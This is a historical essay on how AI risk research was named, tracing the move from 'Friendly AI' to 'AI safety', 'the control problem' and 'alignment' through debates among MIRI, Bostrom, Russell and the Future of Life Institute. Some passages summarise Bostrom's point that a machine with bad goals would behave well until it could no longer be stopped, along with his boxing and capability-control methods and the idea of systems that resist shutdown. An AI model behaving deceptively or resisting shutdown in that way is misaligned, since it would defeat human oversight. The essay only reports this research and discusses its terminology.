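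Muehlhauser said he had moved MIRI from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because technical work got far more traction with academia and attracted cleverer people. To explain the work, he compared it to writing autopilot software. Autopilot developers want certain guarantees about how the system will behave, so they design it very differently from a program that only has to solve a problem with as little effort as possible. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and other algorithms, and that builders who had thought about safety from the beginning would have built something else.

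Steinhardt was not convinced that they had to. He thought that the more technical safety research people did beforehand, the later in development they could add the safety. Amodei described a vision system that Google might sell within 10 or 20 years, which could fly a plane or guide a robot but whose inner workings nobody understood. He doubted that an AI with such a part would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky mostly agreed about vision, provided the learning algorithm was well understood. He worried about the parts that choose actions, especially those that let the system modify itself, because an error there could permanently change its goals.

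They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky said that if he drew from a barrel 1,000 times without a failure, he would happily believe that the next draw had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, but only if it came from the same barrel. After 10,000 runs of a policy in simulation, he argued, a run in the real world is a draw from a different barrel, and a superintelligence would face conditions that nobody could have tested beforehand. He doubted that testing could get anyone even to 90 per cent confidence. Unlike Yampolskiy, though, he was willing to accept a machine that was only probably safe. When Steinhardt pressed him, he said he would be happy with 99.999 per cent.

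Muehlhauser gave the example of engineers who send a rover to Mars. They test some parts statistically, prove that others have certain properties, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays damage something. He wanted the same for AGI, with more effort because failure would be much worse. Yudkowsky thought such comparisons might help people who had never seen what verifying a computer chip or writing space shuttle software involves, but he warned that the real problem was "a bit more difficult than that". Muehlhauser corrected this to "a lot more difficult". Steinhardt objected that the rover's designers could rely on its very restricted surroundings, because "there's not that much stuff" in space.

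The comparison provided no more of a method than Yampolskiy's borrowings from safety engineering had, but it kept the conversation on engineering. Steinhardt and Amodei argued about how much to test and when to add the safeguards, and neither thought MIRI was building a robot companion. They were unusually well informed, so their response is weak evidence of how the comparison would work on others. Their own vocabulary was mixed, with Steinhardt speaking of "safety research" and Amodei asking Yudkowsky what he would put into "your Friendly AI".

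### Muehlhauser's list of candidates

The old term was still in use when Muehlhauser and Bostrom published their article on why we need Friendly AI, online in December 2013 and in print in March 2014. Also in 2014, Muehlhauser asked on his blog and on LessWrong what to call the subject of MIRI's research. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, he considered the possible names one at a time and, for most of them, imagined an objection.

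| Name | Listener he had in mind | Objection he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Someone looking for a serious research programme | It sounds whimsical, as if MIRI were building C-3PO |
| Safe AGI | AI researchers and sceptics | "So everyone else is working on unsafe AI?" Or else: making such a machine safe is impossible, so the research is a pipe dream |
| AGI safety | AI researchers | The same complaint that it insults everyone else, though he had never heard anyone make it |
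| High-assurance AGI | AI researchers who know how limited today's high-assurance systems are | Nobody could be that sure of an AGI, so the promise is even harder to believe than "safe AGI" |
| AGI control (or superintelligence control) | People concerned about the rights of conscious machines | Confining and controlling them repeats the wrongs of slavery |
| Ethical AGI | People who distrust philosophy or reject objective moral truths | It sounds confused, assumes that such truths exist, and suggests that choosing the goal is most of the work |
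| Beneficial AGI | People who respect mathematics and engineering | It sounds like cranks writing about how AGI must be "nice", with no maths |

"AGI control" came from Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence soon made "the control problem" a rival name. "High-assurance AGI" came from computer science. Engineers design high-assurance systems, such as autopilots and Mars rovers, from the start to give unusually strong guarantees, because lives or billions of dollars depend on them. The term therefore summed up Muehlhauser's argument of the previous October. He dropped it because nobody would expect as much assurance about an AGI as about the software that controls European trains.

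These were nearly all guesses about what listeners would say. Muehlhauser offered some evidence only for the "safety" names. He wrote that AI researchers already talked about "AI safety", "agent safety" and "safe reinforcement learning" without offending their colleagues. He added that people like being safe and that governments like to say they are paying to keep the public safe. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because those researchers did not also claim that their colleagues' work might end in human extinction, but it did at least come from people outside his own circle. He finished by calling "AGI safety" his "least-disliked term".

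He was also willing to let a name mislead people a little. He liked "AGI control" because it brings to mind containment, which most people find more believable than an unconfined machine that is somehow safe. He thought it was fine if they learned later that containment probably wouldn't work.

### The case against "safe"

The longest reply to the post is apparently by Yudkowsky, since its writer speaks for MIRI's technical research and Muehlhauser responded that he didn't blame the writer "(or was it Bostrom?)" for picking "Friendly AI". The writer gave three reasons for disliking "safe AI".

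He argued first that the term "safe AI" gives people the mistaken idea that AIs are naturally dangerous for some mysterious reason and need an added part to hold them back, like the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to harm a human. In his view, almost any self-improving system would be indifferent to whether people exist and would use their atoms for something else. He thought people would have to build the machine from the ground up to want something very close to what humans want, because there was no short list of threats to patch. He compared the idea of an added restraint to a "safe paperclip maximizer", a machine that still cares only about making paperclips but somehow never hurts anyone.

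He also called "safe" a "technophobic codeword". If someone campaigns for "safe nuclear power plants, instead of the nuclear plants we have now", engineers who like nuclear power will hear an accusation that the present plants are unsafe and suspect that no plant will ever satisfy the campaigner. He wrote that most of MIRI's supporters came from technophile backgrounds and had watched this happen with nuclear power, genetically modified food and drug regulation, and that they saw "safety" as a word their enemies used to demand unlimited spending on tiny risks. Many people already thought MIRI argued that even a slight chance of dangerous AI justified extreme measures, although he had repeatedly rejected that argument.

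Finally, "safe" implies a guarantee that nobody can give. He could not imagine Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, supporting a project for "safe computing", because everyone in that field knows that no system is perfectly safe.

He would have accepted "high-assurance AI", which at least made people think of designing a system from scratch to support certain guarantees. Otherwise he wanted a name with no associations, perhaps from Greek or Latin. He wrote that "Friendly AI" was there "to just not sound like anything, more or less", but by 2014 it had plainly failed at that. Another reader thought it now sounded like a companion robot, and others said that people took it to mean an AI that is your friend or one that obeys orders. Someone suggested "Certus-AI", from the Latin for "dependable", and someone else pointed out that it resembled "certifiable".

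### Muehlhauser's replies

Muehlhauser took up the example of Schneier, who might not support "safe computing" but happily works in a field called "computer security". That name implies that people can achieve some security, but nobody takes it as a claim that any computer is perfectly secure. Technophiles do not object to it, and many work in the field. Like everyone else, they also want their self-driving cars to be reasonably safe. So he thought the objections to "safe AGI" mostly did not apply to "AGI safety". "Safe AGI" describes a machine that someone claims to have or to be building, while "AGI safety" describes a subject that people can study even if they never succeed.

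He agreed that "safety" might suggest a small number of threats to patch. He called this "more of a concern", though still a small one, and said that a first name need not explain everything. He compared "AGI safety" to a rung on Wittgenstein's ladder, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's image for statements that readers use to reach an understanding and then discard. Once a listener had accepted the name, MIRI could explain that the whole system needed designing from the ground up. He wrote that engineers already design other safety-critical systems this way because almost any design will misbehave in some state or environment. Even most computer scientists did not know that, he added, so he would have to teach them that too.

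He also thought the objector was worried about the wrong audience. Technophile donors were not the bottleneck. MIRI was short of brilliant researchers, and if it could attract them the money would follow. They would not come for a "whimsical home-brewed term", particularly alongside an arrogant tone and little sign that MIRI knew the related academic work. (He was fairly blunt about his own institute.)

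In the same reply, Muehlhauser added that he would shorten the name to "AI safety" where "we don't mind being less specific" and the audience did not know what "AGI" meant. One reader called "AGI" a term of art that the public would not recognise, though another thought its technical sound might help MIRI recruit mathematicians. Muehlhauser presented the shorter name as a convenience, but it also broadened the subject to include problems such as faulty self-driving cars, because "AGI" was the only part of the name that limited it to machines with general abilities.

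### Which objections held up

The comparison with computer security shows that the objection about perfect safety is wrong. The objection also counts against the term the objector preferred, "high assurance", which implies a much stronger guarantee than "safety" does. If the objector was Yudkowsky, he had already told Steinhardt that he would accept a sufficiently small chance of failure. It might be impossible to recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure, which is a reason to want very high standards of safety, but not to avoid the word.

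The claim that "safe" is a codeword is harder to judge. The best evidence against it is that several LessWrong readers, just the sort of technophiles the objector had in mind, called "AGI safety" or "AI safety" the best name on offer. None of the readers in the discussion seems to have recoiled from it. But they were already worried about AI, so they had no reason to suspect the people using the word. A less sympathetic technophile might dislike "AGI safety" as much as the objector feared, but would probably also dislike "high-assurance AI" once he heard that the alternative was extinction, because much of his suspicion would be about the warning itself. One reader had a related worry, that people have learned from experience how seriously to take a warning and would treat this one as much less pressing than global warming.

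The objection that "safety" sounds like an added part holds up best. Muehlhauser partly conceded it, and other readers understood the words that way. One thought "safety research" meant preventing bad outcomes while a system pursues its goal, not choosing the goal, so "AGI safety" sounded like stopping an unfriendly machine from becoming powerful enough to do harm. Another complained that "safe AGI" would include unfriendly machines too stupid to be dangerous. A third wanted an AI that would help people do far more than they can now, and expected governments and the rich to prefer a "safe" one that only automated existing jobs.

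Those readers had described the name correctly, since Yampolskiy had used "AI safety engineering" for confining machines. For anyone who believed that only a machine with the right goals would save humanity, the name had a serious fault, because a researcher could spend a career on the first rung of Muehlhauser's ladder and still truthfully claim to work on safety. But it also meant that Armstrong's oracles, Yampolskiy's boxes and Yudkowsky's plan for human values could all belong to the same field.

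### Civil servants, readers and an older search

The objector hardly mentioned policymakers. A commenter wrote that he talked to parts of the UK government about the risks of AGI and could never use "Friendly AI" with them without seriously undermining his own points. He was apparently Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who worked with Bostrom, since Muehlhauser's reply refers to what "Toby reports". He called the term an "albatross around our necks" that left people in the field without a usable name for their work. He added that nobody had chosen the term with policymakers or academics in mind, so it was no surprise that a better one existed for that purpose.

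His comment is more useful than the imagined reactions in Muehlhauser's list, because he had to explain the subject to officials. But he reported only that he never dared to use the term, not that any official laughed at it. His comment also isn't evidence for one replacement over another, since "AGI control" or "AGI risk" would presumably have worked in the same meetings. He was, however, glad to hear that "AGI safety" had not offended researchers.

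LessWrong readers also held a poll on the best-sounding name. The front runner was probably "AGI safety", judging by the rest of the discussion. One commenter, who already tended to use the front runner, added that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute still had time to change the term they promoted. Muehlhauser had said beforehand that LessWrong readers were not the people he was trying to reach. Afterwards he pointed out that even they saw better alternatives to "Friendly AI", although he would have expected them to like it more than anyone else did. One voter had taken "best sounding" to mean most effective and assumed that others had too. If so, they were guessing about outsiders, as Muehlhauser had.

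People around the institute had looked for another name well before he ran it. One reader found a 2009 thread on an institute mailing list, in which Tim Freeman, Vincent Fagot and Anna Salamon took part, and copied out the names that nobody had yet suggested in the 2014 discussion. They were "safely scalable AI", "humane AI", "benevolent AI" and "moral AI". All four describe the machine, as "Friendly AI" does, and three of them replace "Friendly" with a similar word. Unlike with such names, people could use "AGI safety" without promising that the machine would be good.

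Readers suggested many other names, including "human-compatible AGI", "benign AGI" and, jokingly, "Human Extinction-free AI". Some supported "Secure AI" because it recalled computer security and because large organisations tend to spend more readily when security is mentioned. Others replied that it sounded like protection against hackers. One of them wrote that a secure facility keeps outsiders out but may well have nuclear bombs inside.

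### After the debate

MIRI was still using several of these names that August. Within a few paragraphs on its blog, MIRI (2014) used "AI safety engineering" (Yampolskiy's phrase), "AGI safety" (Muehlhauser's favourite) and "high-assurance AGI" (a version of the objector's phrase). MIRI repeated the argument that an AGI is hard to verify, and added that verification will become even harder if algorithms become more difficult for people to inspect.

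The post then argued that the problems of AGI safety are more than an extension of the problems with narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. MIRI would not have needed to make this argument under the name "Friendly AI", which very few people working on narrow systems ever applied to their own work. With "safety" in the name, it had to explain why its problem differed from theirs. MIRI soon adopted the term "aligned" as well. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" in current research from around 2015.

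## The rival names of 2014: "control problem" and "alignment"

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, before MIRI had settled on a replacement for "Friendly AI". In its ninth chapter, "The control problem", Bostrom asks how to keep a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours in almost every field, from acting against its makers' interests. The book became a bestseller, so many readers first met the subject as the "control problem". By the end of the year, MIRI and the textbook author Stuart Russell were using a different word, "alignment".

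### The control problem and its two halves

Bostrom starts from a problem that economists know well. A project's sponsor has to worry that the people doing the work will put their own interests first. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary from December 2014, explains that the people who build a superintelligence have a similar worry about the machine. An employer can watch a new employee for a few months before trusting him with the accounts, but Bostrom thought such a trial would fail with a superintelligence, because a machine with bad goals would have good reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. A summary on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, points out that developers would therefore need their control methods in place before the machine became superintelligent.

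Bostrom sorted the possible methods into two groups. He called one "capability control", which means limiting what the machine can do. Developers might seal it off from the world, weaken it by withholding hardware or information, or secretly test it and shut it down if it crosses a set limit. They might also reward it for good behaviour, perhaps with cryptographic tokens it could not make itself. These methods all have weaknesses. For example, a sealed machine is useless unless it lets some information out, and a very clever one might work out a great deal from the little that people tell it.

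He called the other group "motivation selection", which means shaping the machine's goals. Developers might write down the goals themselves, or make them so modest that the machine has no use for the rest of the world. They might tell it to work out what people would want after careful thought, and then do that. Or they could start with a mind whose motives are already decent, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent.

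Bostrom expected that people would eventually have to rely on motivation selection. The reading group's summary gives as one reason that confining an AI mostly delays the danger until someone less careful builds an unconfined one. "Control problem" was therefore a slightly misleading name, since it suggests boxes and off switches, while Bostrom hoped mainly to shape the machine's values.

Some of the book's critics concentrated on off switches. The science writer Brian Clegg reviewed it favourably but thought Bostrom had neglected the ways people could cut an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, expected that people would simply change the algorithms of any AI whose decisions they disliked. Both might have raised the same objections whatever the problem was called.

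### How Bostrom used "safety"

Bostrom also wrote about safety, at first in the ordinary engineering sense. *Book Review* (2026), a blogger's account of the book, reproduces a passage on the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging. Automation also helped end the crash, because the exchange's software suspended trading when prices moved too far. Bostrom concluded that some systems need "pre-installed and automatically executing safety functionality", because people react too slowly to supervise them. He added that this would matter for superintelligence too, so he saw some continuity between ordinary engineering safety and safety from the catastrophe that worried him.

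According to *Superintelligence 29*, from the same reading group, Bostrom's last chapter listed technical work on "machine intelligence safety" among the things that might be worth paying for, along with promoting good practice among AI researchers. So Bostrom used "safety" for the work people might do on the difficulty he called "the control problem".

Oxford University later distinguished between the two terms in much the same way. It used "control problem" for Bostrom's idea in a submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of British university research, and credited his group's work with "the introduction of AI safety as a focus area for philanthropic funding". Universities write these statements to claim as much influence as they can, and this one dates from after "AI safety" had become the general name. It is decent evidence of how the two terms came to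 be used, but not of what funders called the subject in 2014.

### Who disliked "the control problem"

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalled years later that MIRI and Russell were both looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" in 2014, because the work was becoming a real field. Neither liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began using it in public.

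Bensinger was partly repeating what Yudkowsky had recently told him, and he warned readers to take his summary with a grain of salt. He had shown it to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI after Muehlhauser. Soares replied that, on a skim, it didn't quite match his own recollections, though it was maybe "better than nothing". He didn't say which parts he remembered differently, so his doubt could apply to any part of the account, including the claim that Russell disliked the word "control". If Russell did object to the word in 2014, he had dropped the objection by 2019, when he subtitled his book *Human Compatible* "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control".

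The reasons for disliking it are easier to document. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital, wrote that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and people had to wrestle with it. He preferred "alignment" because it suggests pointing the rocket the right way to begin with. (Muehlhauser had rather liked the hint of containment in "AGI control".)

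Yudkowsky objected to "AI safety" for much the same reason raised in the 2014 debate, that "safety" sounds like an added part. He wrote that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down, because a bridge that falls down is just a bad bridge. Similarly, he thought nobody should first build an advanced AI and then look for a way to make it produce good outcomes. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, since civil engineers do study structural safety as a subject, but they study it as part of learning to build, which is roughly what he wanted for AI.

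Yudkowsky began the article containing this criticism in March 2015 and last updated it in January 2017. The early versions don't seem to contain the paragraph about rival names. They also call the subject "value alignment theory", which he later changed to "AI alignment". He probably wrote the complaint about "AI safety" when that name was already winning, so it can't explain why MIRI chose "alignment" in 2014.

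### Russell's essay of November 2014

Russell used the new word in public in his essay "Of Myths and Moonshine". He was replying to computer scientist Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, which the website Edge published on 14 November 2014. Lanier argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of religion and that it damaged a useful technical field. He also objected that people used "AI" both for a set of algorithms and for a myth about a new creature, and he wanted entirely different words for the two.

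Russell agreed that many arguments about dangerous AI were bad, including those about machines that suddenly become conscious and evil. As in his textbook, he was concerned about a machine that is very good at making decisions but has a badly specified goal. He now gave a short mathematical reason why a small omission from the goal could matter so much. If the world has *n* variables and the goal mentions only *k* of them, the machine will often push the rest to extreme values, because doing so does not hinder its goal and may advance it slightly.

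A system that runs a city's traffic might be instructed to shorten journeys, with no mention of noise. It would then allow noise to increase whenever that saved even a second, and could end up deafening residents, which nobody intended. Russell compared this problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Russell proposed that AI researchers change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted on its website, he added that they would have to "solve the value alignment problem even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that work around people. He thought the issue was intrinsic to AI, much as containment is intrinsic to nuclear fusion research. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his bridge example, though Russell's example, oddly, is about containing something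 dangerous.

Russell meant something fairly specific by "value alignment". Another contribution to Edge describes how a household robot might learn what people value by watching them. It sees its owner make coffee every morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns to act so that its owner gets what he values, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell admitted in a set of slides that this would be difficult because humans are irrational and weak-willed and their values differ across cultures. Yampolskiy had given up on moral machines for similar reasons in 2011, but Russell was more hopeful because people leave behind enormous amounts of evidence about what they do and what others think of it.

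The essay did not immediately change what others called the subject. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Russell advised, covered it on 8 December under the headline *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). But at least one reader saw the new word's commercial appeal at once, and offered what he called "just a branding suggestion". A firm whose trading software rewrites itself, he wrote, would want to know that the new version still had the goal of making the firm money. Such a firm might pay an institute that could keep an AI's goals fixed, but would have less use for one concerned with "friendliness" and the fate of humanity.

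### From "Friendly AI" to "aligned" at MIRI

MIRI changed its own wording that autumn. Bensinger later checked the drafts of its research agenda and found that they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI had already used the word "aligned" in some earlier wording, which called a system "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

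By one account, MIRI got the term when Bensinger picked it up from Russell's essay. The essay can't have appeared before 14 November, and the drafts had changed by the 20th, which leaves very little time. Bensinger remembers the term coming from an earlier conversation with Russell. That fits the dates better, though they don't rule out the essay.

Russell apparently gave MIRI the word "alignment", but the evidence doesn't settle whether he coined "the value alignment problem". Yudkowsky credits him with the phrase, but someone who hosted Russell at an event reported that he denied coining it. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had written about "value alignment" between users and software agents in 2002. Few people cited their paper, and nobody seems to know whether Russell had it in mind.

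MIRI announced its finished technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*). In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

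Much of the agenda concerns reliability. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which a program that designs circuits by simulated evolution had to produce an oscillator. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. This solution would not have worked in a simulation that contained only the parts the researchers thought relevant. Like Yudkowsky in his argument with Steinhardt, they concluded that good test results would not be enough, and that people would need to understand in theory why a superintelligence should behave well.

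They wanted that theory to come first in "safety-critical applications where mistakes can put lives at risk". This repeats Muehlhauser's argument about autopilots, and "safety" has its ordinary engineering meaning. In both the agenda and Bostrom's book, the word refers to a familiar kind of requirement for a system, while a newer term names the special problem.

Their use of "aligned" was not quite consistent. Their definition required an aligned system to be reliable as well as to have good goals. A few paragraphs later, they wrote that reliable, error-tolerant designs "are only beneficial if they are aligned with human interests", which treats alignment as separate from reliability and is closer to Russell's sense. In MIRI's next agenda, Taylor et al. (2016) counted both specifying the right values and tolerating mistakes about them as approaches to "aligning" machine-learning systems.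 By then, Bensinger says, "aligned" was shorthand for aligned with the interests of the system's operators, which is much less ambitious than having beneficial goals.

MIRI also kept using other terms. In March 2015, Fallenstein (2015) told a meeting of physicists, in *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, that such a system was one "we'd need to design for safety from the ground up". They had probably never heard of alignment, and "safety" needed no definition.

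### Christiano's "AI control"

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, was still writing a blog called "AI Control" in 2016. He used the term to mean making sure that AI systems don't "competently pursue the wrong thing". He placed it between "AI safety", which was broader, and "value alignment", which was narrower because it concerned only how a machine acquires human values.

He renamed the blog "AI Alignment" sometime between 2016 and 2018. His subject had not changed much, so he was now using "alignment" in a sense close to his old "AI control", wider than Russell's sense and narrower than Yudkowsky's. Bensinger blames part of the later confusion on a misunderstanding in 2014. Russell took both "Friendly AI" and "alignment" to be about giving a machine good goals that make it defer to people. MIRI meant the whole job of getting good results from powerful AI, by whatever technical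 means worked, and apparently nobody noticed the difference at the time.

### Whether two names replaced one

One simple account is that two terms replaced "Friendly AI". "Alignment" became the name of the technical problem, and "AI safety" became the name of the field around it. On this account, if a team built a sealed computer for testing a powerful AI without letting it affect the outside world, but did nothing to change the AI's goals, the work would count as AI safety but not as alignment.

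| Name | Whose meaning | Does the team's work count? |
|---|---|---|
| Control problem | Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, confinement is one of his methods |
| Value alignment | Russell, 2014 | No, the AI's values stay as they were |
| Aligned AI | MIRI's agenda, December 2014 | No, an AI with bad goals is still pursuing them inside the box |
| AI alignment | Yudkowsky, on Arbital | Yes, if it helps to produce good outcomes |
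| AI control | Christiano, 2016 | Probably not, since the AI still pursues the wrong thing |
| AI safety engineering | Yampolskiy, 2011 | Yes, it was the technique he worked out in most detail |

Boxing an AI clearly counts as "safety" work, but people disagree about whether it counts as "alignment". MIRI's own usage is unclear. Bensinger says that MIRI's idea of the alignment problem included boxing from the start, but the definition in MIRI's agenda describes only what a system pursues. In another comment, Bensinger counted making an AI too dim to think of deceiving people as alignment research. He did not necessarily count cutting it off from the network, because that changes the AI's surroundings rather than the AI.

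Yudkowsky wanted "alignment" to be the name for the whole field. Arbital's *AI alignment* defines the term as the research topic of building advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The definition expressly includes the debate over how quickly an AI might gain abilities, which is a forecasting question. A critic later called the definition "extremely bad", because nearly everyone in AI thinks their work leads to good outcomes and could claim to be doing alignment. Some people who were around at the time remember "alignment" as a replacement for "AI safety", after the older name had become too vague.

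Nobody in 2014 seems to have planned to have one name for the problem and another for the field, but usage drifted that way. Christiano's scheme in 2016 already put the study of a machine's values inside a larger subject called AI safety. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, lists "AI safety" as the parent topic of its *AI alignment* page. The broader name was easier to use for a field that would include people who never work on a machine's goals, such as those who build sealed computers or advise governments.

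## The Future of Life Institute's conference and open letter, 2014–2015

By the end of 2014, people worried about superintelligence had a bestseller and the support of Stuart Russell, but few other AI researchers had joined them. A new organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), set out to recruit more. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and then published an open letter that thousands of people signed. The letter's slogan was "robust and beneficial" AI. The word "safety" does not appear in it, although many people who discussed the letter that month called its subject "AI safety".

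### A volunteer group with famous friends

In April 2014, 33 people met at the home of Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, to discuss technologies that might threaten humanity's existence, according to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. They decided to form the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Tegmark's co-founders were his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's early donors. FLI had no paid staff, but the actor Alan Alda chaired its launch event in May, and Morgan Freeman joined its scientific advisory board. When asked why Freeman was there, Krakovna said he was an experienced science communicator.

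Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had also co-founded, reported FLI's launch under the headline *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). FLI described its own mission more cheerfully, as "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". Tegmark recounted the institute's history in the epilogue of his book *Life 3.0* (2017). SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes the institute's goal in similarly positive terms, as "technological stewardship" to improve the quality of life.

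FLI's founders were more direct when they wrote to people who already shared their worries. In 2014 they told potential volunteers that they hoped to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines, and to make AI safety a more mainstream topic. MIRI had just decided to concentrate on technical research and leave outreach to others, and FLI's founders had useful contacts at Harvard and MIT. The founders already knew the term "AI safety" when they helped write the open letter, which did not use it.

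### Three days in San Juan

The conference, titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January. Tallinn paid for it. The eleven-member scientific organising committee included Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. It also included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, who had led a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American association for AI research. Nobody from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute was on the committee.

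Many people from both institutes came as guests, however. The group photograph's caption names 79 people, including Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord. They spent the weekend with machine-learning researchers such as Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, as well as economists, lawyers, and the philosophers Wendell Wallach and James Moor, whose machine ethics Yampolskiy had attacked in 2011. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, also attended.

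The programme on the Future of Life Institute's web page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four main sessions, which covered the economic effects of AI, how and when people might build human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and the law. The institute gave the page that heading some time after the conference, and the word "safety" is not in any of the sessions' titles or descriptions. The organisers asked speakers on human-level AI to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics until the session on the intelligence explosion, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn gave talks in that session, and Yudkowsky joined the panel. Its list of questions included whether "friendly AI" was possible, so the older name was still in use, at least in quotation marks.

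FLI kept reporters out so that people would speak candidly. It also applied the Chatham House rule, which it took to mean that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the meeting "genuinely secretive" and reported that the organisers would not provide a full list of attendees even afterwards. AI researchers had some reason to be wary of journalists. One LessWrong reader recalled that when he asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, about the ethics of machine learning at a 2014 conference, Bengio asked whether he was a reporter.

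Aguirre remembered the mood in Puerto Rico as positive and collegial. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, a magazine article written after a later FLI letter called for a pause in AI research, he added that giant companies were not yet competing with one another at the time of the conference.

The participants agreed on a list of research worth doing and a short letter supporting it. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the first drafts. According to FLI's review of its year, *2015* (Conn 2015), "essentially everyone" had signed by the end of the weekend. FLI was describing its own success, but its account fits the total of just over 70 signatories that CSER reported on 11 January. The participants did not agree that superintelligence was likely or dangerous, and the letter did not require them to.

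### The letter and its signatories

The letter, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long. It first describes the progress of AI research and its possible benefits, including an end to disease and poverty. It then recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

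The slogan "robust and beneficial" appears in the open letter's title and twice in its text. The words "safety", "superintelligence", "risk" and "danger" do not appear. Its closest thing to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

More than 1,000 people signed the letter within days, and more than 11,000 eventually did. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, signed, as did Stephen Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. People who had spent years disagreeing about Friendly AI also signed, including Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Hibbard and Yampolskiy.

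LessWrong readers were delighted by who had signed the letter but unsure whether to sign it themselves. In a thread on the letter, *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, one asked whether they should avoid looking like "a giant LW puppy" barking loudly just as serious people began to pay attention. Another thought this was unlikely to be a problem, because the list already had so many unfamiliar names that the forum's members would not stand out.

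### Verification, validity, security and control

The list of research is much longer than the letter. AI Magazine, the AAAI's publication, printed a version at the end of 2015, which appeared online the following February as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016). The paper defines "robust" more exactly than the letter does, to mean that a system's benefits "are guaranteed".

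The paper begins with near-term questions about jobs, law and ethics. It then divides the computer science into four parts, based on the different ways a system can fail to do what people want. The second half, about the long term, uses the same four parts.

| Part | Question | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that a self-driving car's software meets its formal requirements | Prove that a system will still meet them after it rewrites itself |
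| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Ask a robot vacuum cleaner for a clean floor, not for the most dirt | Have a powerful system learn what people value |
| Security | Can an outsider manipulate it? | Detect break-ins and malicious software | Put a system that may misbehave in a "container" |
| Control | I built it wrong, so can I fix it? | Let a driver take over from an automated car | Build a system that will not resist shutdown |

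Verification means showing that if a system's surroundings satisfy certain assumptions, its behaviour will satisfy certain requirements. Developers had already done this for some ordinary software. Russell and his co-authors give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. A robot is harder to verify because its designers know only part of the world it will work in. If it also learns from experience, useful guarantees based on the available theory often require an impractical amount of data.

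A verified system can still go wrong if its requirements are bad or the assumptions about its surroundings are false. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to collect as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will repeatedly tip the dirt out and clean it up again. Proving that it meets its requirement won't reveal this problem, which is a failure of validity. Nobody can prove that the requirement itself is right either, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

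Security deals with people who tamper with a system, and control deals with what its owners can do once it is running. The paper's main near-term examples of control are vehicles and weapons, whose designers may want a human to approve decisions or take over.

Most of the subjects that MIRI and Yampolskiy had worked on appear under the same headings in the long-term half. Yampolskiy's problem of how to confine an AI becomes a security problem in which the attack comes from "within" the system. Value alignment comes under validity, with the word "aligning" in quotation marks. Control includes MIRI's work on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to stop people from switching them off or changing them. Someone who had never heard of Friendly AI could read all this as a harder version of familiar computer science.

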